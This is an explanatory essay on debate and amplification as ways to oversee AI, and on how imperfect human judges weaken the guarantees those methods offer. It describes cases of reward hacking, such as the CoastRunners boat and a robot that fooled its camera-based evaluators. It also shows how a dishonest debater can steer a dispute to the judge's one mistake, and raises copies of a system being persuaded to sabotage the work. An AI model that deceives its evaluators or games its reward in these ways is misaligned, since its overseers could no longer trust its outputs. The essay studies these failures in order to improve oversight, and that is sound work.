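# Imperfect human judgement and the guarantees of debate and amplification

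## Why can a human overseer not supply a perfect reward?

Debate and amplification are two methods that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018 for training AI systems on work that people cannot check by themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of an AI system, and the system then learns from the combined answer. The argument that each method should work depends on human judgement being more reliable than it is.

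In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a score, called the reward signal, for what it does. Training changes the system so that it earns a higher score. When the score comes from human judgement, the overseer is the person who judges, with or without AI help.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which set out the standard form of amplification, sorts tasks by where their training signal can come from. Some tasks have an algorithmic signal. In Go, for example, the rules settle who won, so a computer can score millions of games without human help. Other tasks need a human signal. No formula defines what a photograph shows or what counts as driving well, but people can label the photograph and recognise good driving. A third group of tasks is beyond human scale, such as setting economic policy, securing a large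 computer network or designing a city's transit system. Nobody can take in enough of the problem to judge whether a given decision was good. One could wait to see how the economy grew or how the trains ran, but the paper puts the delay for the transit system at ten years per data point, which is too slow for any system to learn much.

### Demonstrating, judging, and judging in pieces

The most direct way for a person to supply a signal is to demonstrate the task, such as labelling an image or steering a robot arm, and have the system imitate them. This limits the system to roughly what the person can do.

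Few people could work the joints of a simulated robot through a backflip, but most can tell whether they have just watched one. DeepMind (2017) reported that around 900 pieces of human feedback were enough to teach a simulated robot the movement. The researchers used the feedback to train a second model to predict what the person would say, so nobody had to score every attempt. Such a model is now usually called a reward model, and it supplies most of the reward signal in the overseer's place. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) built a research programme on this arrangement in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. Their main stated assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. The exception they give is a bare yes or no, which is about as hard to check as to work out, although evaluation becomes easier again if the system has to explain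 its answer.

A reward model saves labour, but it adds no knowledge of what is good. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who introduced debate in *AI safety via debate*, observe that a system fitted to human answers cannot improve on them, except by removing unsystematic errors. Likewise, a model fitted to human scores can, with enough data, average out an overseer's occasional mistakes, but it will learn a mistake the overseer makes every time as if it were part of the goal.

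When the whole result is too hard to judge, a person can still judge small parts of the work, such as one step of an argument or one cost estimate in a transit plan. Debate and amplification both rely on these smaller judgements.

### Where the signal goes wrong

A human overseer's reward signal can have four different faults. People often conflate them, but fixing one may do nothing for the others.

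The goal may be impossible to write down in full. Leike and colleagues note that users have only an implicit understanding of what they want, and a scoring rule captures only the part that somebody thought to make explicit. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recall an AI player in the racing game CoastRunners that never finished the course because it could score highly by crashing round in circles. The score was a reasonable measure of racing well until the AI was trained hard to maximise it. The main reason for putting a person in the loop is that people can recognise a good result they could not have specified, but the reward signal is then subject to that person's limitations.

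One of those limits is that the overseer does not see everything. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be grasping the object to evaluators who judged it from the camera image. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as a guide to depth. A better view will often solve this kind of problem, but when the evidence for a task is a whole computer network, there may be no view that a person could take in.

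An overseer can also see everything and still fail to understand it. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of its game, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. An overseer judging the move by itself would probably have scored it poorly, even with the whole board in view, and training on such scores would have taught the program to stop playing moves like it. Rewarding a bad answer matters more for safety than penalising a good one. Irving and colleagues point out that an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for a human to detect, and an overseer who misses the flaw will reward the answer.

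Finally, overseers who see and understand may still be biased or inconsistent. Most of what follows relies on the distinction between these two failings. In a blog post reporting on an article by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and three colleagues, Jason Collins describes a bathroom scale that always reads four kilograms too heavy and another that gives a different reading each time someone steps on it. The first has a systematic error, so weighing yourself again doesn't help. The second has a random error, which varies from one weighing to the next, and the average of many weighings will come close to the truth. If b is the systematic error and σ the typical size of the random one, the average of n independent readings has an expected squared error of b² + σ²/n, so taking more readings reduces only the second term.

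Suppose nine judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each has a one-in-five chance of error on every question, independently of the others. A majority vote will be wrong on about 2 per cent of questions. If all nine instead share a misconception that makes them wrong on the same fifth of the questions, the vote will be wrong on 20 per cent. Each judge is 80 per cent accurate in both cases, so individual accuracy alone does not determine how reliable the vote is.

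People make both random and systematic errors. The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise* gives an example of random error in a profession that is supposed to have very little of it: fingerprint analysts judge the same print differently at different times. As an example of systematic error, Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment on anchoring, the pull that an irrelevant number exerts on an estimate. The last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. In a large crowd, some of this effect might cancel out because people have different digits. But overseers who score the same AI answer all read the same numbers in it, so the anchoring would bias them in the same direction.

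A human overseer may also have no settled judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite findings that people assess their own values differently when the order of the questions changes, and that some people contradicted their earlier answers after hearing an argument about what a rational choice would be. It is not obvious which answer a reward signal should match.

### Inferring the goal from behaviour

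If people are poor at saying what they want, a system could try to infer it from their behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring the reward function (the rule that assigns a score to each action in each situation) that a person seems to be pursuing. It works well enough where people act more or less rationally. But to do better than the people it watches, a system has to know which parts of their behaviour were mistakes, so it needs a model of human error. Christiano and colleagues object that such a model would be extremely complex and that no data could confirm it, because nobody ever observes people's true preferences.

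Armstrong and Mindermann turned this worry into a proof. They describe a person as a reward function R and a "planner" p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the behaviour π, where p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, so the behaviour alone does not determine R. To prove this, it is enough to take the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. A chess player who keeps losing may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at it, and the games alone are consistent with both.

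Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual answer in such cases, does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair: a person's preferences and their way of pursuing them. Among the simplest pairs are a person who wants nothing and acts as they do regardless, and a perfectly rational person who wants exactly to do whatever they in fact do. A worse problem is that reversing both halves of the true pair, so that the person has the opposite preferences and pursues them in the opposite way, leaves the behaviour identical and the description hardly any longer. Simplicity therefore cannot be used to distinguish a person's values from their negation.

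The result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a notion that nobody has pinned down. The further claim that the sensible interpretation of a person is more complex than the absurd ones is a conjecture with qualitative support. The paper does not present the problem as hopeless. People often agree when they interpret one another's wishes and mistakes, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the data, and one could try to build those assumptions into a machine. But somebody has to supply them, and the machine's inferences will be only as good as the assumptions.

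A slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a badly wrong inference about their reward, as Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the gap between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank every possible course of behaviour in the same order, to 1. A standard model in this field assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, with some randomness. For that model and a wide class of others, Skalse and Abate prove that behaviour can depart from the model's prediction by an arbitrarily small amount while the gap in the inferred reward comes arbitrarily close to 1. This might happen with someone who barely cares about an outcome, because they act almost the same whichever way their faint preference points, so a tiny misreading of their behaviour reverses the inferred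 preference.

Skalse and Abate's results for particular errors match the distinction between random and systematic error fairly closely. An algorithm that misjudges how random a person's choices are still recovers the right ranking. If it misjudges, however slightly, how heavily the person discounts the future, nothing guarantees that the inferred goal is within 0.5 of the true one, and a gap of 0.5 on this scale means the two are nearly unrelated. These are worst-case theorems, so they rule out a general guarantee but don't imply that every inference fails. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible goals, or asking for a guarantee that holds only with high probability, might recover some guarantee. In a longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also work out how much ambiguity remains for each of the common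 models. Inference from behaviour may well be useful as one source of evidence among several, but we would still need to know how people go wrong.

### Many easy judgements for one impossible one

Debate leaves the final decision with a person and tries to make that decision easy. Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until a judge picks as the only winner the one that gave the most true, useful information. In an example from Irving and colleagues, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to assess that last claim, rather than compare every possible destination. The hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", so that training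 rewards honesty. Irving and colleagues support this with a theorem about an idealised judge.

Amplification spreads the work over many questions instead of following one line of dispute. A person deciding which of two transit designs is better might ask copies of the AI system separate questions about usefulness, cost and risk, and then weigh the answers. In later rounds of training, the copies' questions can be split again. The system learns to give directly the answer that the person and the copies reached together, which makes it a more capable assistant for the next round. As Christiano and colleagues explain, the standard for a good transit system is implicit in how the person chooses the subquestions and combines the answers, rather than written down.

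Both methods are mainly meant to help an overseer who cannot see or understand all of the work. Neither does much by itself to correct an overseer's bias or inconsistency. Someone still has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, or how much extra cost a more reliable train service is worth, and in amplification a mistake in one such decision can spread to every answer that depends on it. The arguments for both methods mostly set this problem aside by assuming that people get the easy judgements right, which leaves open how far the guarantees hold when those judgements are imperfect too.

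## What does the case for debate assume about the judge?

In the debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues, two systems, Alice and Bob, each state an answer and then argue in short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge then picks the winner by an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, meaning one system's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to win as often as it can.

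Alice and Bob can each defend any answer they like, including the same one, whereas a lawyer has to argue for the client. The debates are only for training, and afterwards a user can take the opening answer and skip the rest.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can in the game's Nash equilibria (pairs of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone), and that training by self-play will get close to such an equilibrium. They treat the claim as an empirical one that could hold for some questions and judges and fail for others.

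Even in this informal version, the judge has to follow some unnatural rules. A debate stays short because it pursues a single line of argument, so a debater who changes course loses. In the holiday example, if Alice answers Bob's "Bali" by switching from Alaska to Hawaii, the judge should give Bob the win, even if Hawaii is the best choice. A debater can also win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. If Bob makes one moving argument and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, Alice should win, although Irving and colleagues expect that a judge may be tempted to side with Bob anyway. The debate should end when the losing debater can think of nothing more that would change the judge's mind, even if the judge feels sure earlier.

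### The theorem about an idealised judge

The formal support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time, such as 2ⁿ, quickly becomes impractical as n grows. The class P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding a solution is slow, as with a very large sudoku. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves. PSPACE includes all of P and NP, and most computer scientists believe it is much larger than either.

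Irving and colleagues replace the human with a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. H can solve the problems in P by itself. If an AI system proposes a solution x and H only checks it, the pair can solve the problems in NP, because the answer to question q is yes exactly when some x passes the check, written ∃x. H(q, x).

Now let Bob reply to x with a statement y. Alice needs an opening that survives every possible reply, which is ∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all". Further rounds add further alternations:

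∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …)

Every problem in PSPACE can be written in this form, with a number of alternations polynomial in the size of the question. This is a textbook result, and the theorem about debate follows from it almost at once, because a debate is this formula played as a game. Alice chooses the statements marked ∃ and Bob chooses those marked ∀. Alice has a winning strategy if the formula is true, and Bob has one if it is false. So if both play optimally, the debater who wins H's judgement shows which answer is right.

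Irving and colleagues illustrate this by counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes lie between 1 and 16. The true answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice says seven. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range, and her two counts have to add up to seven, so at least one is false. Bob points to a false count, Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue until a single number is left.

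| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | Alice's counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 | 4 and 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 15 |

The judge checks whether 15 is prime, finds that it is 3 × 5, and awards the win to Bob. Each round halves the range, so about 60 rounds would settle a dispute over the first billion billion numbers. The judge would only have to do some additions and test one number. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false half to point to.

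### What the theorem takes for granted

Irving and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that this model is simplified, with judges who are "limited but free of error" and debaters who have unlimited computing power. The theorem also applies only to optimal play. They call the complexity results "analogies only", meant to show that human supervision need not, in principle, limit what the systems can do.

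In the prime game, a single error by the judge can produce the wrong answer. There are 31 primes from 1 to 128. Suppose the judge classifies every number in that range correctly except 91, which looks prime to many people but is 7 × 13. If Alice claims there are 32 primes, she can give true counts for every range that doesn't contain 91 and add one to every range that does. Bob will correctly trace the false count to 91, but the judge will think 91 is prime and rule for Alice. The judge is right about more than 99 per cent of the numbers, but the debate still ends with the wrong answer because a debater who knows the judge's one mistake can steer the dispute to it.

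The theorem also assumes that the judge can be chosen to fit the problem. For any problem in PSPACE, "we can choose a polynomial time judge" before whom optimal debate solves it. In practice, the judges are people who already have their own ways of judging, and instructions or training can change these only to a limited extent.

Unlimited computing power matters because Bob has to know which half of the range contains the lie. For a range of 2ⁿ numbers, every known way to find out takes time that grows exponentially with n. If Bob cannot do the count, Alice can lie without being caught, even if the judge is perfect. She can also do this if she is a much stronger debater than Bob, although Irving and colleagues point out that using the same trained model on both sides keeps them evenly matched.

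No practical system will reach optimal play. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters who come close will still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

### The 2018 worries about real judges

Belief bias is the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion rather than by whether it is valid. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, particularly if his argument rests on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues infer from their theorem that there is some threshold of judging ability above which only the systems' own capacity limits debate, and they ask whether people are above it. But the theorem shows only that a perfect judge is above the threshold, and the case of 91 suggests that a high rate of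 correct answers may not be enough.

They suggest several remedies in case people are not good enough judges. Several judges could vote. Developers could give more weight to people who judge well. Tests might identify these people, since the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West could partly predict belief bias from measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness. Different instructions may also help, because people score higher on science tests when asked what they know instead of what they believe. Practice might make people better judges. The evidence on giving them more time is mixed. Two of the cited studies found that time pressure affects belief bias, and another found that it does not.

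Voting is the weakest of these remedies against belief bias because it doesn't remove errors that the judges share. Selecting and instructing judges could at least reduce those errors. Debaters may also learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt if the reverse is true.

The remaining remedy is to find out which questions people cannot judge and not rely on debate for those. This requires debaters to be able to say that a question is too hard. Irving and colleagues would have the judge reward an admission of ignorance only if the debater also shows that the ignorance is justified, since otherwise pleading ignorance would win every debate. Developers would notice if the systems pleaded ignorance all the time, but they might not notice when a debater should have admitted ignorance and didn't, if its opponent couldn't show this.

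A judge may also fail to understand the debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is in a certain lemma on page 1729, and Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. They narrow the dispute to one small inference. The judge may not know what a "left adjoint" is, but can still see that if the free functor is the left adjoint of the forgetful functor, and there is only one left adjoint and one forgetful functor, then there is only one free functor. Alice cannot deny the premises, because she has already said that the first mistake comes after them.

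They expect this example to leave readers uneasy. The judge checks the form of an inference without understanding most of its words, and a statement that looks logical could contain a flaw that the other debater fails to point out. Irving and colleagues also suspect that people would make more mistakes when they can take in only part of a debate at a time. In theory, a judge who can take in only three statements at a time can still decide a debate of a hundred, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score.

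Even a judge who is neither biased nor confused may be unable to decide some questions. Many judgements involve weighing several lines of evidence, but a debate follows only one. A debater could state an overall assessment and let the opponent attack any part of it. This works perfectly if the considerations simply add up, but Irving and colleagues are not sure it works otherwise. Human reasoning also relies on concepts that nobody knows how to formalise, so a judge who lacks one of these concepts has no rules to check an argument against. The best argument may also use a method of reasoning that people have not discovered. For example, a debater who wanted to use statistics with a judge who had never heard of probability would first have to convince the judge that probability theory is sound, which might be impossible.

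How much this matters depends on how the judge fails. Irving and colleagues write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." One easy test of theirs is to ask the judge's opinion after each statement. If the opinion is still switching sides at the end, the debate is not working. However, a judge who settles early on a falsehood would pass, so the test is better at detecting confusion than bias.

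### The human as an oracle

The 2018 theorem allows the honest debater to do an exponential amount of work and is not designed to keep the number of human judgements low. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses both problems. It models human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers any question in a single step. This oracle, called H, answers yes or no.

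A task is then a program that consults H along the way, and the program can be a list of instructions in English. In one example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn writes instructions to search the literature, leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. The program consults H to decide whether a flaw is clear. People could check a program of T steps by judging every step, which might take as many as T judgements.

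The debate avoids almost all of this work. Alice writes a complete transcript of the program's run, including the answers she predicts H would give wherever the program consults H. Bob names one step he says is wrong. A verifier, the set of rules for deciding the winner, checks only that step and asks H at most one question. Bob wins if the step is wrong; otherwise Alice's answer stands.

This works because each step depends only on earlier ones. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must not follow from those before it, and Bob can find that step by running the program himself. If the transcript is correct, he has no such step to name. The honest debater does work proportional to T log T, only slightly more than it takes to solve the problem, however much computing power a dishonest opponent has. The number of human judgements doesn't depend on the length of the transcript.

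During the debate, Alice and Bob rely on their own predictions of what people would say, and only the verifier's question goes to a real person. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that a real person must answer it because the purpose is to ensure that the systems make decisions people would agree with. They concede that their model may overstate the debaters' power by assuming that their predictions are accurate on every question. If Bob predicts wrongly, he may challenge a step that people then approve.

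The guarantee covers only tasks that someone could write out as steps people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a less technical account of the same work, gives a reason to think this isn't very restrictive in principle. Human judgement and whatever an AI system does are both computations, so a version of the system's reasoning in steps people can judge should exist and be only polynomially longer. That version could still be far too long to write down in practice, for instance if the system uses shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of data. If the debaters expand only the disputed parts of such a shortcut, the result is the problem of obfuscated arguments, where neither debater can find the faulty step.

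### When people disagree with one another

So far we have assumed that H always gives the same answer to the same question. Real people don't, and this randomness causes trouble for debate. Irving and colleagues had already noticed the problem in simulations but left it open. If each step involves some chance, a dishonest debater can pick outcomes that are plausible one at a time but lead to an extremely improbable result.

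Brown-Cohen and colleagues solve a version of this problem. In their second model, H answers each question at random with a fixed probability of yes, like a rater drawn from a large pool. At each step, Alice states what she believes that probability is. To draw the answer, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, and the answer is yes if the result is no greater than Alice's probability. As long as one debater picks at random, the other cannot control the draw, so Alice can no longer choose convenient outcomes. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge the stated probability. The verifier then puts the question to many people and compares the share who answer yes with Alice's probability.

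In the caffeine example, Alice might leave out a study and estimate a 3/4 probability that a person would call the study clearly flawed. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study. Alice wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise Bob wins. The honest side is guaranteed to win with probability at least 3/5. Repeating the debate enough times and taking the majority result can raise that probability as close to 1 as needed.

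The guarantee holds only for tasks where shifting H's probabilities by at most a small amount δ shifts the probability that the program outputs yes by less than K times δ, for some K that is not too large. Many ordinary tasks violate this condition. For example, if a contract passes only when a reader approves all 1,000 of its clauses, and the reader approves each with probability 0.999, the contract passes about 37 per cent of the time. If the probability for each clause drops to 0.998, it passes about 14 per cent of the time, so K is above 200. The number of human judgements the debate needs grows with K², so here it would need more of them than simply reading all the clauses.

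The number of judgements is "constant" only in the sense that it does not grow with T, and it can be very large even when K is small. With K = 1, the published protocol's formula requires the verifier to collect roughly 20 million answers to settle one challenge. Nobody would run the protocol with that number, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. The theorem is evidence about how the number of judgements scales, not a realistic estimate of that number.

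### Right according to whom?

All of these guarantees define the right answer in terms of H. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* says the aim is for training to give a system the same incentives it would have if people could judge every step without limit. If people would get some of those steps wrong, a debate that works perfectly will reproduce their mistakes.

If the judge thinks 91 is prime, an honest debater in this model is one who says there are 32 primes up to 128. The caffeine example works the same way. If a study has a serious statistical flaw that only one rater in ten would notice, Alice wins by putting the probability at 1/10 and would lose by insisting on the flaw. This may be what we want when the question is what people value, since there may be no better standard than what they would say after unlimited reflection, but on a question of fact, what they would say can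 be false.

Letting H answer at random allows for random error but not for systematic error, which remains no matter how many people the verifier asks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that H is likely to be flawed in practice, both because people make mistakes and because a reward model trained on limited data is often used in their place. They end by asking whether debate could still work if H is wrong on some questions, which is the subject of later work.

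One response is to assume less about the judge and more about the task. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) drops the second debater, because it may not be realistic to expect two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Instead, a single AI system proves its answer to a verifier. The protocols require the computation to be robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of H's answers are wrong. An average over thousands of ratings may well be robust, but the drafting of laws and contracts, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use to motivate their own work, is not. They mention companies and governments that lost millions over misplaced commas. A second result in the paper covers oracles that are low-degree polynomials, but there is no obvious reason to expect human judgement to be that regular.

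### Two weaker demands on the judge

A judge who makes certain kinds of mistakes may still be good enough. Abram Demski's essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* and Rohin Shah's reply propose different answers about which kinds are acceptable. Factored cognition is the idea that people can settle hard questions by splitting them into parts small enough to judge.

Shah's condition requires every question to have a tree of subquestions that supports the correct answer. The judge can verify the answers at the bottom of the tree, and can verify each answer higher up if told the correct answers just below it. The judge must also never accept a wrong answer when the subanswers are true. A debater who lies therefore has to include at least one false subanswer, because the judge would otherwise reject the claim. The opponent challenges that subanswer, the liar has to support it with another false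 one, and eventually they reach a claim at the bottom that the judge can see is wrong. In debate, only the debaters must be able to find the tree, whereas in amplification the person has to split questions into subquestions.

This is a weaker requirement than never making mistakes. The judge may be unable to answer the original question and may reject any number of good arguments, as long as it accepts the one in the tree. But it must never approve a bad inference from true premises.

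Demski starts from a judge who approves bad inferences. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", a counterargument that shows the judge what is wrong with it, and that the same holds for bad counterarguments. He also changes the scoring so that the judge assesses each statement as it comes, as if nobody would answer it. A debater gains one point for a reply that seems decisive, the opponent loses two, and either can concede. In his example, someone asks what to do with $100. One system suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move to a flat that does not allow pets, and proposes doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes.

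The scoring is meant to reward honesty at every turn. If a reply convinces the judge with probability s, and the opponent then defeats it with probability f, the expected gain is s − 2f, so replying beats conceding only when s is more than twice f. If lying is more than twice as hard as refuting a lie, a debater should gain by replying honestly to a lie but not by replying dishonestly to the truth. Demski admits that the argument is rough and that some lies will be much easier to sustain than others.

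The case for debate also needs an assumption about false counterarguments. If every true argument has a convincing false counterargument too, both sides can go on for ever and the judge cannot tell them apart. After discussing this with Shah, Demski conceded that his scoring does not solve the problem. Shah thought one has to assume that convincing dishonest replies are not always available. Demski would prefer to assume only that they are harder to find in training.

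The judge who thinks 91 is prime fails Shah's condition because they accepted a wrong answer to a question at the bottom of the tree. Under Demski's condition, the mistake does no harm as long as Bob can point out that 7 × 13 = 91 and the judge then does the multiplication. Demski's condition seems closer to how people behave, since we often accept something false and then change our minds when somebody explains the error. But it requires someone to be able to explain each error, and a long argument may have a flaw that neither debater can find.

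It also supports a weaker guarantee. In the prime game, the judge never checks the half of the range that Bob leaves alone, and accepts Alice's count for it because a competent opponent would have objected if it were wrong. Demski is uneasy about asking a judge to assume that at least one debater is honest. In his version, the judge weighs each claim on its merits, so the later rounds correct the judge's errors but add no computing power. He therefore argues only that debate can reach NP, though he doesn't rule out that it might do better.

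Neither condition covers a judge who sees that 7 × 13 = 91 and still believes that 91 is prime. This would be rare in arithmetic, but belief bias would lead us to expect it on questions where people have strong prior convictions.

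## What does amplification assume about the person who splits the task?

A debate judge rules on an argument that two AI systems have laid out, but the person in amplification chooses which subquestions to ask, answers the smallest ones themselves, and combines the answers. They can make a mistake at any of these steps, including by leaving out a subquestion that matters.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues call the person H, the AI system in training X, and the person working with several copies of the system Amplify^H(X). Given a question Q, H asks a subquestion Q₁ and X returns an answer, A₁ = X(Q₁). H reads A₁ and then asks another subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H gives a final answer A, and X learns to produce A from Q in one step.

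Consulting a person about every training question would take far too long, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate the person. It only has to learn how to choose subquestions and combine answers, which should take much less data than learning the whole task. Four processes then run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with help from X, and the researchers record every subquestion and every answer.
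2. H′ trains on these records to predict what H would do.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X.
4. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers.

At first X answers at random, so it doesn't help H. H can still answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X handling the easy questions, H can manage slightly harder ones, and X learns those next. X's target, Amplify^H(X), improves as X does, and should always be a little better than X by itself. If all goes well, X ends up behaving roughly like an enormous team of copies of H. If every question splits into two, ten levels of questions make a team of 1,023 copies, and twenty levels make more than a million.

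X does not keep the tree of subquestions. Each round of training splits a question only once, and X may find shortcuts that look nothing like the person's method. But there is no outside score to correct X, so if H has a consistent bad habit, H′ will learn it, X will learn it from H′, and the next round of subanswers will contain it.

### Five tasks without a person

Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five toy problems. One was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle of 64 items is repeated k times. To find its position after twelve shuffles, H asks where it is after six, then where an item starting from that position will be after six more. The other problems were to evaluate a variable defined by a chain of other variables, add up a function over all inputs that match a pattern, find the distance between two points in a network, and find which tree in a forest contains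 a given point.

The experiments compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trains on the true answers. Amplification learned all five tasks with at most a modest slowdown, although it needed about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task.

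In all of these experiments, H was a hand-coded program that always split questions and combined answers correctly. For the smallest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item, it received the true answer directly rather than from X. In the network task it also checked X's work, and returned a question mark instead of an answer if X gave a first step that was not next to the starting point. Christiano and colleagues write that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

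The experiments do show that a system can learn stably from a target that keeps changing and isn't tied to an external score. They also show errors building up. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions at one depth than X was on questions one level shallower, because it relied on several of X's answers all being right. X was then less accurate than the amplified system it was imitating. Because the questions were split perfectly, all of this error came from the learned models.

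### The case that people can split real tasks

Christiano and colleagues assume that a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy. They argue that this is in several ways easier than managing a team of people. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10 per cent better than one. The copies can work one after another, so a task may be suitable even if it can't be divided among people working at the same time. And the copies are trained only to answer the question they are given, so the person doesn't have to deal with office politics or conflicting interests. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite having all of these problems.

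This is a reasonable argument that X will keep improving for a while, but a weaker one that X will end up right. A team can do better than its members on average and still share a blind spot, which repeated rounds of training will preserve while everything else improves. The comparison with organisations also leaves out that employees know a great deal about their project. In amplification, a copy may see only its own subquestion, and when the material is too large for anyone to read, H also sees only small parts of it.

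Christiano and colleagues sketch three levels of subquestions for the transit system, from comparing the cost of two designs down to estimating interest rates and the disruption from building work. The list looks sensible, but it comes from people thinking about how they would approach the problem, and nobody used it to choose a transit system and then checked the choice.

### How errors add up in a tree

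Suppose the final answer depends on a tree of 1,023 questions and is right only if every question is handled correctly. If each question has an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance of a correct final answer is 0.99^1,023, or about 0.003 per cent.

Voting fixes this with modest extra work. If five people handle each step and the majority decides, a step fails only when at least three of them get it wrong, which happens about once in 100,000 steps. The whole tree then fails about 1 per cent of the time.

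Now suppose that people are right about 99.9 per cent of questions, but the remaining 0.1 per cent mislead everyone. The chance that at least one of the 1,023 questions is misleading is about 64 per cent, and voting does not reduce it.

| Errors at each step | Tree fails with one person per step | Tree fails with a majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of random error | More than 99.99% | About 1% |
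| 0.1% of questions mislead everyone | About 64% | About 64% |

Many questions will mislead most people but not all, and voting on these makes a wrong answer more likely. If 60 per cent of people would get a question wrong, a majority vote among five people will be wrong 68 per cent of the time, and a vote among 101 about 98 per cent.

These figures rest on the assumption that every step matters. In many real tasks, some errors do no harm; one bad estimate of maintenance costs, for example, may not change which transit design is better. But the assumption fits arithmetic well, and the pattern is easy to see there. EleutherAI, an open research group, had the language model GPT-3 work out nested sums one step at a time. Its accuracy was 66 per cent on the shallowest problems, 39 per cent with one more level of nesting and 17 per cent with two more. When the model answered directly, its accuracy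 fell from 15 per cent to under 2 per cent, so splitting the problem still helped a great deal.

### Reliability and security amplification

In 2016, Christiano named a separate approach to each of the two kinds of failure. Reliability amplification combines several copies that each fail occasionally into a group that fails much less often. Security amplification makes it harder to find the inputs on which every copy fails.

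He worried mainly that a copy would stop being corrigible, meaning that it would no longer try to help or accept correction, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary mistakes. In *Universality and security amplification*, he imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. A large group of copies can cope with this, because two of them are very unlikely to feel the urge on the same day. He then imagines a clever argument that persuades a copy of him to sabotage the work. More copies don't help in this case, because if ten of them saw the argument, it would persuade all ten.

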